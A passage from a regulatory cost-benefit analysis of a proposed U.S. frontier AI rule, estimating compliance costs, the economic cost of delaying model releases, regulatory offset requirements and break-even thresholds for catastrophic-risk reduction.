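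Split among 15 companies, 5,000 hours a year comes to 333 hours each, or about two working weeks a quarter for one person. At $200 an hour, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) still called quarterly reports too heavy a burden and asked for one or two a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted only one. By the Commerce Department's own figures, cutting four reports to one would save the industry at most $750,000, so either the companies' main worry was something other than money or the estimate was too low, which it may well have been. The estimate covered only reporting, and the proposal did not require companies to run any tests.

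The time of Commerce's own staff also counts as a cost of the rule, and California's figures could help estimate it. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's budget but not what developers would pay. According to the analysis, the state's Justice Department would spend about $2 million a year on eight posts and outside consultants, or about $250,000 per post. Commerce could apply that rate to its own staff.

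When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add roughly €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent, to the cost of an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000. Outside checks might add another €3,000 to €7,500. The estimate concerned products such as software for screening job applicants, because the proposal did not yet have rules for general-purpose models. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $3.3 billion a year, and 4 percent of that is about $130 million a year per company, or $800 million for six companies.

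Commerce's official estimate therefore scales to $1 million a year, which is too low because verification takes far more work than filling in a form. The official European estimate scales to $800 million a year, which is probably too high because a model that costs ten times as much to train does not need ten times as many auditors. Commerce would do better to price each duty separately, as the table does for ten large developers, six of them very large, and five smaller frontier developers. The amounts are assumptions, except for California's rate for government staff.

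| Item | Assumed yearly cost | Total | Share not in the baseline | Added by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, model tests and risk assessments | $8 million for each of 10 developers | $80 million | 20% | $16 million |
| Yearly audits | $3 million for each of 10 | $30 million | 20% | $6 million |
| Verifiers' fees | $10 million for each of 6 | $60 million | 75% | $45 million |
| Developers' staff who work with verifiers | $4 million for each of 6 | $24 million | 75% | $18 million |
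| Security for model weights | $15 million for each of 6 | $90 million | 50% | $45 million |
| Transparency and incident reports | $200,000 for each of 15 | $3 million | 33% | $1 million |
| Commerce's own staff | 56 posts at $250,000 | $14 million | 100% | $14 million |
| All items | | $301 million | | $145 million |

The verifiers' fees are based on a team of about 20 people at $500,000 each. METR has six staff working inside Anthropic, but a licensed verifier would need more because it would have to judge the company's governance and risk monitoring as well as its models. The $3 million for an audit is much less than the tens of millions that the largest technology companies pay their financial auditors.

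Security is the least certain cost. These companies mostly have the corporate security needed to keep criminals away from model weights, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service might require isolated data centres and new hardware. If that cost each very large developer $150 million a year instead of $15 million, the rule's total added cost would rise from $145 million to $550 million. Which figure applies would depend largely on the minimum requirements Commerce sets for frameworks.

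For a very large developer, the duties in the table would cost about $40 million a year before subtracting the baseline, or 1.2 percent of its minimum AI spending. The burden would be heavier for a company that only just counts as large. It would pay about $11 million a year, while the bill's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year. Such a company would be funded mainly by investors, since it must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the same three years.

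Fines don't belong in the total. A penalty of $1 million a day moves money from a developer to the Treasury without using up resources, so Circular A-4 treats it as a transfer. The registration fees in the House bill would pay for some of the Commerce staff in the table, so including both would count the same work twice.

### Holding back one model

The House bill requires no prior approval, so a delay could come only from an emergency order, a Commerce requirement to fix weaknesses before release, or one of the waiting periods that some people in the industry now support.

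Suppose the government delays a new model's release by three months, in which the model would have brought its developer $2.5 billion in revenue. Customers would have gotten $5 billion of value from it in that time. Instead, they spend $2 billion on the next best models, half on rivals' models and half on the developer's own older model, and get $3.9 billion of value.

| Over three months | Without the hold | With the hold | Change |
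|---|---|---|---|
| Value to customers, before they pay | $5.0 billion | $3.9 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| Cost of running the models | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Net value to society | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| The developer's revenue | $2.5 billion | $1.0 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Rivals' revenue | $0 | $1.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |

The developer would correctly tell Commerce that the hold cost it $1.5 billion, but $1 billion of this went to other companies. The loss to society is also $1 billion, but this is a separate amount, equal to what customers lost because the substitutes were worse, minus a small saving on running costs. Economists divide net value into consumer surplus (what customers gain beyond the price) and producer surplus (what sellers earn beyond their running costs). The money already spent on training the model is not a cost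 of the hold, because it is gone with or without the hold.

A two-month hold would cost about $670 million on the same assumptions. The result depends far more on how good the substitutes are than on the length of the hold. If a rival's model were nearly as good, so that customers still got $4.7 billion of value, a three-month hold would cost society only $200 million, even though the developer would lose just as much revenue. With no substitute, it would cost $4 billion. A hold on every developer at once would cost more than a hold on one, because customers could turn only to older models.

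The rivals' nationality also matters, because the 2003 Circular focuses on effects on Americans. Suppose rivals keep $550 million of their extra $1 billion after running costs. That profit is a transfer between Americans if the rivals are American, but if they are Chinese, it leaves the country and raises the American loss from $1 billion to about $1.55 billion.

Some sales would be delayed rather than lost. A company that planned to buy the new model in March may buy it in June and keep it just as long. Commerce should subtract only part of the value of those later sales from the cost, because a model that launches three months late also becomes obsolete sooner after its launch.

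To include delay in a yearly estimate, Commerce would need to predict how often delays would happen. In this example, one three-month hold every two years would cost an average of $500 million a year, more than three times the compliance cost. A rule that never held back a model would avoid that cost but lose one of the stronger ways to make developers fix a weakness.

### Slower growth, medicine and defence

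In the analysis so far, the hold affects only one model, and the developer keeps building the next one in the meantime. The cost would be much larger if every later model were also delayed. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to economic growth and the rule leaves AI permanently three months behind where it would have been, GDP would be 0.125 percent lower every year, a loss of about $39 billion a year. Over a decade, that would cancel most of the rule's benefit in the earlier central illustration.

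On this assumption, even a permanent lag of one day would cost about $425 million a year, nearly three times as much as compliance. An estimate of forgone benefits can therefore outweigh everything else in the analysis, so Commerce could work for months on estimating the price of an audit and learn almost nothing about whether the rule's costs exceed its benefits.

Delays to medical progress could matter even more, because analysts value deaths from disease in the same way as deaths from a catastrophe. About 3.1 million Americans die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a three-month delay would result in about 7,700 more deaths, a loss of $109 billion at $14.1 million each. Many of the patients would be old. If they had ten discounted years left on average, using HHS's value for a year of life would reduce the loss to about $47 billion.

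Delaying a model by three months may not delay a drug by three months. A new drug typically spends years in clinical trials, and a better model doesn't make patients recover or relapse faster. A laboratory could also start with the older model and switch later. Commerce would have to identify which step in developing a drug the delay would hold up, and often there might not be one.

Withholding a model that finds software flaws both harms and helps security. It slows companies' repairs, which leaves people exposed for longer, but it also keeps the model away from attackers. The best outcome might be for defenders to get the model first, and the House bill leaves some room for that. The commerce secretary could limit an emergency order to particular people, purposes or channels of access, so a hospital or a software company might keep using a model that the public could not. A narrow order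 would lose much less of the model's benefit than a complete ban, and Commerce should estimate the two losses separately.

The evidence for these figures is no better than the evidence for the probability of catastrophe. To estimate forgone benefits, Commerce would need to know how much AI will add to growth or health, whether the rule would slow AI, and how much of the loss would be permanent. If AI added 0.05 percentage points a year to growth instead of 0.5, the $39 billion estimate would fall to $3.9 billion. If the rule held back one weak model without changing the pace of research, the estimate would fall to nearly zero.

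Some benefits of AI may also be forgone in the baseline, because a serious accident could lead Congress to impose much harsher limits than the FRONTIER Act. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities went almost thirty years without ordering a new reactor, although orders had already been falling. A rule that prevented a serious AI accident might bring some of AI's benefits sooner.

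Estimates of AI's benefits and dangers also have to rest on the same assumptions about AI progress, because very capable AI could plausibly do the most for living standards and the most damage. Commerce could not fairly assume rapid progress when estimating the danger and slow progress when estimating the growth the rule would delay, and a trade association could not fairly do the reverse. Both could start from the slow and rapid scenarios in the LEAP forecasts.

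### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The AI Dilemma*, which predates the paper on safety spending, Jones (2024) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the gains AI might bring. The numbers below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

In the simpler of its two models, society decides how long to keep using a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. It makes sense to continue as long as

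*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and *g* is the growth that AI brings. At the start, 1 percent times 6 is 6 percent, which is less than 10 percent, so society carries on. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to live for and less use for another dollar. They should stop when it reaches 10.

How quickly *v* gets there depends on risk aversion. Jones uses a standard formula for the satisfaction from consuming *c*, *u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*), where *γ* is risk aversion and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*.

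- If *γ* is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three.
- If *γ* is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.
- If *γ* is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with consumption up 27 percent and a 2 percent chance.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society should never start, whatever the value of *γ*, since 2 percent times 6 is 12 percent. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The result depends just as much on the value of life, *v*. HHS's current figure for a year of life implies a *v* of about 11 instead of 6, which would make even a 1 percent risk too high from the first day.

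The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. Jones also tries a version in which consumption becomes unlimited immediately. In half of the cases, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

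| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, even unlimited consumption barely raises the acceptable risk, because satisfaction has an upper limit and people who already live comfortably are fairly close to it. Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more, because people gain years of life, which are also what they stand to lose. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), quotes Jones as calling this increase the surprise of the paper.

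With a 1 percent yearly chance of death and future years discounted at 1 percent, a person can expect 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 discounted years of life. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. A three-in-four chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer life alone would justify a 25 percent risk. Higher consumption raises the acceptable risk to 29 percent. This result also changes little under a different value of life. With *v* at 11 and *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk for growth alone falls from 4.9 to 2.8 percent, but with longer lives it falls only from 29 to about 27 percent.

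Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects health. With unlimited consumption and *γ* at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. The increase occurs partly because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the model counts the welfare of everyone in it. The 91 percent figure would therefore not apply for an agency that left future people out of its main total.

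Jones compares having AI with never having it, whereas the Commerce rule would at most make AI arrive later. An opponent of the rule might cite the 29 percent to dismiss a risk of a few percent, but that would misuse the paper. In Jones's model, with *γ* at 2, a three-month delay is as bad as an extra 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk if AI only raises growth, and 0.16 points if it also halves the death rate. So a three-month pause could be worthwhile even for a society that would accept a 29 percent risk to get AI at all, provided the pause cut the risk by more than 0.16 points.

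The FRONTIER Act rule might not achieve that. In the earlier central illustration, it lowered the risk by about 0.047 points over a decade, slightly less than the reduction needed to justify a three-month delay to all of AI, even without any medical gains. The comparison is unfavorable to the rule because the model assumes that AI brings 10 percent growth and longer lives on the day it arrives. If those gains came more slowly, less would be lost by waiting. But the comparison suggests that the rule's effect on the overall pace of AI matters more than its compliance cost, and that Commerce should look first for requirements that reduce risk without slowing AI overall.

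Jones did not intend the paper to settle whether to stop AI. It leaves out safety research, and notes that waiting may be best while research is still lowering the risk. It also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would dispute. A later post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option to pause to the model. The post's original results came from faulty code, and a correction in August 2025 found that some pauses were worthwhile after all. Commerce could use the model to show which assumptions matter, but the model cannot supply the main estimate of forgone benefits because changing one parameter moves its result from 4 to 33 percent.

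### A cost cap that ignores benefits

A rule whose benefits far exceeded its costs could still conflict with Executive Order 14192. The order requires ten repeals for each new rule and limits the total cost of an agency's new rules, minus the savings from repealing old ones (Federal Register, 2025). For fiscal year 2025, that net cost had to be well below zero. In later years, the OMB director sets a limit for each agency, which the agency may exceed only if the law requires it or the director approves in writing, according to the order's text on govinfo.

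As OIRA's acting head, Clark (2025) explained the accounting in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*. Agencies still count benefits under Executive Order 12866, but not under the cap. They may not subtract from a rule's cost any effect they have usually treated as a benefit, such as lower medical bills from a safety rule. A rule that costs $145 million a year therefore needs the same offsets whether or not it prevents a $100 billion disaster.

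Forgone benefits may count toward a rule's cost. Clark tells agencies that lift a restriction to count the full value of the activity it had prevented, meaning consumer and producer surplus minus fixed costs. The guidance uses the same conventions for costs and savings, so OIRA could reasonably expect Commerce to count the value lost when a rule holds back a model. Commerce would then have to find offsets for the growth an AI rule might prevent, without getting credit for the deaths it might prevent.

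The accounting also makes the cost figures larger. Agencies convert costs to a present value in 2024 dollars at a 7 percent discount rate, and OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* assumes that the costs last forever. The present value is therefore the yearly cost divided by 0.07.

| What Commerce counts | Yearly cost | Offsets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance only | $145 million | $2.1 billion |
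| Compliance and a three-month hold every two years | $645 million | $9.2 billion |
| Both, with AI permanently three months behind | $39 billion | $563 billion |

*Before adjusting for inflation since 2024 or for costs that start later, which would lower the present values.*

Commerce could not lower these figures by arguing that Congress itself had imposed most of the duties. For a rule that implements a new statute, Clark makes conditions before the statute the main baseline, both for the cap and for the ordinary analysis. That baseline does let Commerce leave out what developers already spend to comply with state laws.

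The number of deregulatory actions Commerce would need depends partly on whether it combines its regulations into one rule. The FRONTIER Act calls for three sets of regulations. If OIRA treated them as three significant rules, Commerce would need thirty repeals or other deregulatory actions, but a single combined rule would need only ten. Clark warns agencies against combining unrelated provisions to improve their ratio, but these three sets concern the same companies and refer to one another, so a combined rule would be easy to defend.

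Finding ten actions should not be hard, because small ones, such as withdrawing guidance or simplifying a form, count as much as large ones. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in fiscal year 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1, but only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) examines whether the reported savings came from real deregulation or from housekeeping. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) puts the 2026 ratio among economically significant rules at only about two to one.

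Commerce could have a harder time than other agencies finding the savings. In fiscal year 2025 it completed nine deregulatory actions and recorded no savings from them. It can use savings from any of its bureaus, including those that manage fisheries and patents, and can carry a surplus forward. However, it began fiscal 2026 without a surplus.

The government as a whole has far more savings than it needs to offset the rule. Agencies reported savings of $211.8 billion in fiscal 2025, three-fifths of it from the Treasury Department, and OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) projects $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2026. By July, agencies had reached about $1.1 trillion, much of it from a single rule, according to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The $2.1 billion compliance cost is 1 percent of the 2025 savings. To use another agency's surplus, Commerce would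 have to ask the OMB director for permission in writing before sending the rule to OIRA.

The administration has let expensive rules through. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) counted 13 regulatory rules by August, with costs of $45.9 billion, against 70 deregulatory ones. An earlier issue, published when four rules accounted for $41.6 billion, listed a renewable fuel rule as the costliest so far. Rules for which agencies claimed an exemption from the order, as they can for some national security rules, added another $7.1 billion, according to the Forum's *The Daily Dish* (2026). An AI rule with compliance costs of $2.1 billion would not be unusually expensive by comparison.

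The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would also help. Clark allows an agency to issue a rule to meet an imminent statutory deadline before it has found the offsets, as long as it finds them as soon as practicable afterwards. The Act's deadline would qualify because Congress would have set an explicit requirement and date. But the allowance might not cover provisions that an agency chooses to add. If Commerce chose to make developers correct weaknesses before releasing a model, it might need offsets for the resulting delays before it could issue that part of the rule. The cap would then most restrict the requirement that is most likely to change what developers do.

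## Break-even analysis when probabilities are unknown

Commerce could estimate the cost of its rule much more easily than the risk the rule would remove. Break-even analysis starts with the cost and calculates the risk reduction that would justify it, so the agency doesn't need to say how likely a catastrophe is.

The 2003 Circular tells agencies to do a break-even analysis, which it also calls threshold analysis, when effects they cannot quantify are likely to be important. Agencies calculate how small "the value of the non-quantified benefits" could be before the rule "would yield zero net benefits," or how large an unquantified cost would have to be to cancel the benefits. The 2023 draft revision added an example in which an agency knows roughly how bad a catastrophe would be but not how much its rule changes the probability. The reinstated 2003 text has no such example, but it doesn't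 rule out using the method that way.

### The calculation

For one kind of event, the formula is:

required yearly risk reduction = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss if the event happens

This example assumes a rule that costs $1 billion a year and a value of $10 million for each death avoided. An event that kills 50 people is a loss of $500 million, so the rule has to prevent two of them a year to break even. An event that kills a million people is a loss of $10 trillion, so the rule only has to reduce its annual probability by 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for a $100 billion rule and for the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million.

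| American deaths | $1 billion rule, $10 million VSL | $1 billion rule, $14.2 million VSL | $100 billion rule, $10 million VSL | $100 billion rule, $14.2 million VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 events a year | 1.4 events a year | 200 events a year | 141 events a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 14,200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 142 |
| 340 million (everyone) | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 48,000 |

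*Fall in the yearly number of events, or in their yearly probability, at which the rule breaks even.*

The result depends mostly on the choice of event. The higher VSL lowers each threshold by about 30 percent, far less than the difference between the rows.

No AI rule could meet the top row's threshold of preventing two events a year, because the LEAP experts' forecast implies only about one event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage every 25 years. A rule that cost $1 billion a year and prevented every such event would break even only if the events would otherwise have killed an average of about 1,800 Americans each.

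If developers start paying now but the danger is ten years away, discounting at 7 percent nearly doubles the reduction in risk the rule must achieve to break even.

### How Homeland Security has used the method

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used break-even analysis for terrorism rules, which also deal with rare events and adversaries who adapt. One of these rules required people entering the United States by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or a similar document. In the final rule, DHS's border agency said it couldn't estimate the probability of an attack from past attacks because there had been few in the United States, the records didn't show whether the lack of a passport requirement had played any part in them, and the political conditions behind them could change (CBP 2008).

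LaTourrette and Willis (2007) analyzed that rule in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* with a commercial model built for insurers. The model covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets, with probabilities that experts revise twice a year. On its standard settings, terrorism was expected to kill 450 people and cause $1.3 billion in property losses each year. LaTourrette and Willis put the total loss at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. The rule would cost about $360 million a year, so it had to cut terrorism risk by 7 to 13 percent to break even. CBP published a wider range of 3 to 34 percent.

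This version needs a baseline probability because it divides the cost by the *expected* yearly loss. DHS wouldn't estimate that probability from history but took one from a panel of experts, and OMB reviewed the result. Commerce could cite that precedent if it used forecasts from LEAP.

The Government Accountability Office reviewed the border rule in *Department of Homeland Security and Department of State* (2008). It noted the break-even analysis and found that the agencies had followed the required procedures, but did not judge whether the rule could achieve the reduction. It also reported that shorter waits at the border might be worth $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion, against total costs of $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion. If the savings were that large, the rule would need to reduce the risk of terrorism little or not at all to cover its costs. An AI rule might also have everyday benefits,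 such as fewer leaks of customer data, and Commerce should subtract their value from the rule's cost before calculating the break-even threshold.

The other useful precedent concerns airport body scanners. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ordered the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of DHS, to take public comment on them. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center complained that the proposed rule lacked even a break-even analysis. In response to public comments, TSA included one in the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016).

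The scanners cost $204.6 million a year. TSA estimated the losses if a bomber destroyed each of five types of aircraft, valuing deaths at $9.1 million each and adding the cost of the aircraft and the emergency response. To justify their cost, the scanners had to prevent one attack every 5.25 years if the target was a Boeing 737-700, or one every 23.5 years if it was an Airbus A380. TSA left out wider economic damage, such as losses from people becoming afraid to fly, so these thresholds are probably too strict.

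TSA entered "N/A" for the dollar value of the benefits in its accounting statement. OMB reviewed the rule and TSA published it, so an agency can issue a security rule without putting a dollar figure on its benefits. But the border and scanner rules each cost far less than $1 billion a year, so they are weak precedents for using break-even analysis instead of the formal probability analysis that the Circular requires for rules above that threshold.

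Outside reviewers were less satisfied. The Mercatus Center reviewed another TSA rule and gave its break-even analysis of four attack scenarios 4 out of 5 for its treatment of uncertainty, but gave TSA 0 out of 5 for evidence that the rule would work. *Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis* (Belcore and Ellig 2008) examined the 13 economically significant rules from DHS's first five years, which together cost at least $4 billion a year, and called most of the analyses "seriously incomplete". *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro 2009) found hidden assumptions in DHS's break-even calculations and urged the department to move to explicit cost-benefit analysis.

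Secrecy made the scanner analysis harder to check. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment on the proposed rule, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) objected that TSA had classified its study of how much the scanners reduced risk. Commerce could face the same complaint if its best evidence came from tests of whether models can help make a pathogen.

Opponents then took the scanner rule to court. The privacy group EPIC argued that TSA had no substantial evidence that scanners worked better than a cheaper device that detects traces of explosives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, argued that the scanners would cause deaths by pushing some passengers to drive. The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges in *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (2017), a brief unpublished decision that deferred to TSA on national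 security. The judges didn't mention the break-even analysis, so Commerce couldn't claim that the court had approved the method.

### Judging whether the reduction is plausible

As LaTourrette and Willis point out, a break-even analysis gives the risk reduction a rule needs to achieve, which may be very different from what it will achieve. Somebody still has to judge whether the rule can do it. DHS had this problem with identity cards for port workers. No break-even threshold, however low, would have answered GAO's (2013) finding that, eleven years after the programme began, the department had not shown how the cards would improve security, if at all. GAO urged Congress to halt the rule on card readers until DHS had assessed whether the cards worked.

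Most readers would struggle to say whether an AI rule could cut the annual probability of a disaster by 1 in 14,200. Commerce could make the judgement easier by assuming that the rule removes a given share of the risk and reporting how high the baseline risk has to be for the rule to break even. The table does this for the three cost estimates from the previous section, using the earlier central case in which the rule removed 4.5 percent of the risk.

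| American deaths | $145 million a year (compliance only) | $645 million (compliance and a three-month hold every two years) | $39 billion (AI permanently three months behind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.023% | 0.10% | 6.1% |
| 34 million | 0.0007% | 0.003% | 0.18% |
| 340 million | 0.00007% | 0.0003% | 0.018% |

*Yearly baseline probability of the event at which the rule breaks even, at a VSL of $14.2 million.*

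The LEAP experts' forecast of an AI event that kills at least a tenth of humanity is equivalent to about 0.08 percent a year. If the event killed a tenth of Americans, or 34 million people, the $145 million and $645 million versions of the rule would pass easily. They would pass even in the low case, where the rule removes only 0.3 percent of the risk and every figure in the table is fifteen times higher. The $39 billion version would fail in the central case, because the risk would have to be more than twice the experts' forecast for the rule to break even.

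This brings back the forecasts that break-even analysis was supposed to avoid, but they can be much less precise. For the $645 million version, Commerce would have to defend only the claim that the yearly risk of such an event is above 0.003 percent. It would not have to determine whether the risk is 0.01 or 1 percent, which no panel can settle.

### When the event is extinction

Suppose Commerce required developers to file a paper copy of every safety framework, at a total cost of $10 million a year. If the catastrophe is the death of all Americans, the requirement breaks even if it reduces the annual probability of that event by 1 in 483 million. Nobody could show that the reduction would be smaller than that, since an official might notice something on paper that everyone missed on a screen. A rule that forced developers to fix dangerous weaknesses would pass the same test, so the test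 can't distinguish a good rule from a pointless one.

The border rule shows the same effect on a smaller scale. LaTourrette and Willis also calculated how often it would have to prevent a nuclear attack to break even. With the average loss in the insurers' model, $42 billion, it would have to prevent one every 100 years. With the largest loss, $625 billion, it would have to prevent one every 1,400 years. The required frequency fell only because the analysts assumed a larger loss, not because checking passports had become any better at stopping a bomb.

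Lowering the value of a statistical life wouldn't solve this. Even at a tenth of the current value, the paper copies would have to cut the risk by only 1 in 48 million to break even, and no evidence about AI safeguards could distinguish a reduction that small from zero. A trial might show whether audits cut failures by 5 or 15 percent, but it could never show whether paper copies make extinction slightly less likely.

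A very expensive rule can still fail a break-even test if Commerce compares the rule's threshold with a forecast. According to the table, the $39 billion version breaks even only if the yearly extinction risk is at least 0.018 percent, or about 1 in 5,600. But some researchers estimate a much higher risk, so Commerce could justify almost any expense if it were free to choose its forecasters.

### When the rule might backfire

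The same enormous losses can also count against a rule. If it might either lower the risk or raise it, it breaks even only when:

(chance it helps × fall in risk) − (chance it backfires × rise in risk) ≥ cost ÷ loss

Suppose a $1 billion rule has a 90 percent chance of reducing the annual risk of extinction by 1 in a million. A reduction of that size is worth $4.8 billion a year, so the rule appears well worth its cost. But suppose it also has a 10 percent chance of increasing the annual risk by 1 in 100,000, perhaps because it lets a less careful foreign developer take the lead. On average, the rule then increases the risk by 1 in 10 million, a loss of about $480 million a year in addition to its cost. Even if the chance of backfiring were only 1 percent, an increase of 1 in 10,000 in that case would be enough to make the rule raise the risk on average.

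Nobody can rule out chances this small, so an opponent could defeat the rule as easily as Commerce could justify it. Each would multiply a probability too small to check by the same quadrillions of dollars.

The argument about driving in the scanner case was an ordinary use of break-even analysis. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Final Reply Brief* (2016) complained that TSA had never estimated how many passengers would switch to cars. At $9.1 million per death, about 22 extra road deaths a year would have doubled the cost of the scanners. An analyst could at least have looked for an increase of that size in travel and accident data.

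Commerce should therefore publish the threshold for harm as well, which the Circular's wording on unquantified costs allows. Suppose the baseline risk of an event with a million American deaths is 0.5 percent a year. A rule that removes 4.5 percent of that risk lowers it by 0.0225 percentage points, a benefit worth about $3.2 billion a year. After $145 million in compliance costs, the rule would be worthwhile unless it also raised the risk in some other way by more than about 0.0215 percentage points. OIRA could then ask whether the race with foreign developers might plausibly raise the risk by that much.

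### Limiting the size of the event

Commerce could keep extinction from dominating the analysis by capping the loss, valuing every event that kills more than a million Americans as if it killed exactly a million. Covid-19 killed slightly more than that, so the cap would keep the analysis within what the country has experienced. A rule that passed the break-even test with the cap would pass more easily without it, provided the rule didn't make the larger events more likely. But any cap is arbitrary. Raising it to ten million deaths would make the break-even threshold for the largest events ten times easier to meet, and the Circular gives no reason to ignore the deaths above either number.

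Commerce could instead report a separate break-even result for each size of event, as TSA did with aircraft. OIRA could then see that, to break even, the rule would need an implausible effect on small accidents, a modest one on epidemics or an unmeasurable one on extinction. But a rule can fall short of break-even for every size of event considered separately and still be worth its cost. Suppose a $1 billion rule reduced the probability of an event with 100,000 deaths by 1 in 2,500 and the probability of one with a million deaths by 1 in 25,000. Each reduction would be worth $568 million, which is less than the rule's cost, but together they would be worth $1.136 billion.

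Separate scenarios can also hide risk that has shifted elsewhere. LaTourrette and Willis make this point about terrorists, who may switch to a less protected target. Someone planning an attack with AI could likewise switch from a closed model to an open-weight one. Commerce should therefore define each line by the number of deaths from any AI model, rather than by a narrower category such as epidemics caused with the models the rule covers.

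I find it most convincing to justify the rule on mid-sized disasters alone, such as AI-assisted epidemics, and to show larger ones separately, with no weight in the decision. The evidence about such epidemics is better than the evidence about extinction, and developers have less personal reason to prevent an epidemic than to prevent extinction. The break-even thresholds for mid-sized disasters are also high enough that a bad rule could fail to meet them.

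The bioterrorism study described earlier estimated that AI could add 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that would kill about 1.4 million people on average. If those deaths fell evenly across the world's population, about 59,000 would be American, a loss of roughly $835 billion. The table gives the baseline risk at which the example rule would break even on such epidemics.

| Share of the risk the rule removes | $145 million rule | $645 million rule |
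|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (central case) | 0.39% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 0.3% (low case) | 5.8% a year | 26% a year |

Against the study's 0.85 points, only the $145 million rule passes, and only in the central case. The result also depends heavily on where the deaths occur. If attackers struck the United States and a quarter of the victims were American, the $645 million rule would also pass in the central case, because it would need a baseline risk of only 0.29 percent. Commerce could then make a serious argument about how much its safeguards achieve and whom an epidemic would kill.

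This approach counts little of the benefit of provisions against loss of control, which may come mainly from preventing the very largest disasters. Commerce could justify these provisions by noting that Congress asked for them, and describe that benefit qualitatively.

It should also run the test on each major requirement, because a package can pass even if one of its requirements is useless. In the earlier example, letting Commerce hold back a model until its developer fixed a weakness cost an average of $500 million a year. To justify that cost by preventing events that kill a million Americans, the holds alone would have to lower the yearly probability of such an event by 1 in 28,400. If the baseline risk is 0.5 percent a year, the holds would have to remove about 0.7 percent of that risk, in addition to whatever the rest of the rule removes.

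## Comparing the alternatives to the rule

A rule can pass a break-even test and still be the wrong choice. A cheaper rule might provide most of the same protection, or a stricter one might provide much more at little extra cost. The 2003 Circular therefore requires agencies to compare their preferred rule with other options.

### What the Circular asks for

Alternatives can differ in features such as how strict a standard is, when companies must comply, how the agency enforces it, and whether smaller firms get lighter duties. They can also use different tools, such as disclosure, fees and performance standards. The agency could also leave the problem to the states or the courts. Doing nothing is the baseline.

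The agency then orders the options from mildest to strictest and compares the extra benefit with the extra cost at each step. Comparing each option only with the baseline can hide waste. If one rule costs $100 million and yields $300 million in benefits, and a stricter one costs $250 million and yields $350 million, both are better than doing nothing, but the stricter rule costs $150 million more for only $50 million in added benefits.

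Commerce could not adopt every option, because the FRONTIER Act would already require frameworks, audits and verification. Under the Circular, an agency barred by statute from choosing the best option should identify the constraint and estimate its cost to society. Commerce would therefore fully analyse the choices left to it, such as when developers must correct a weakness, and give a shorter analysis of those that only Congress could make.

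### The proposals

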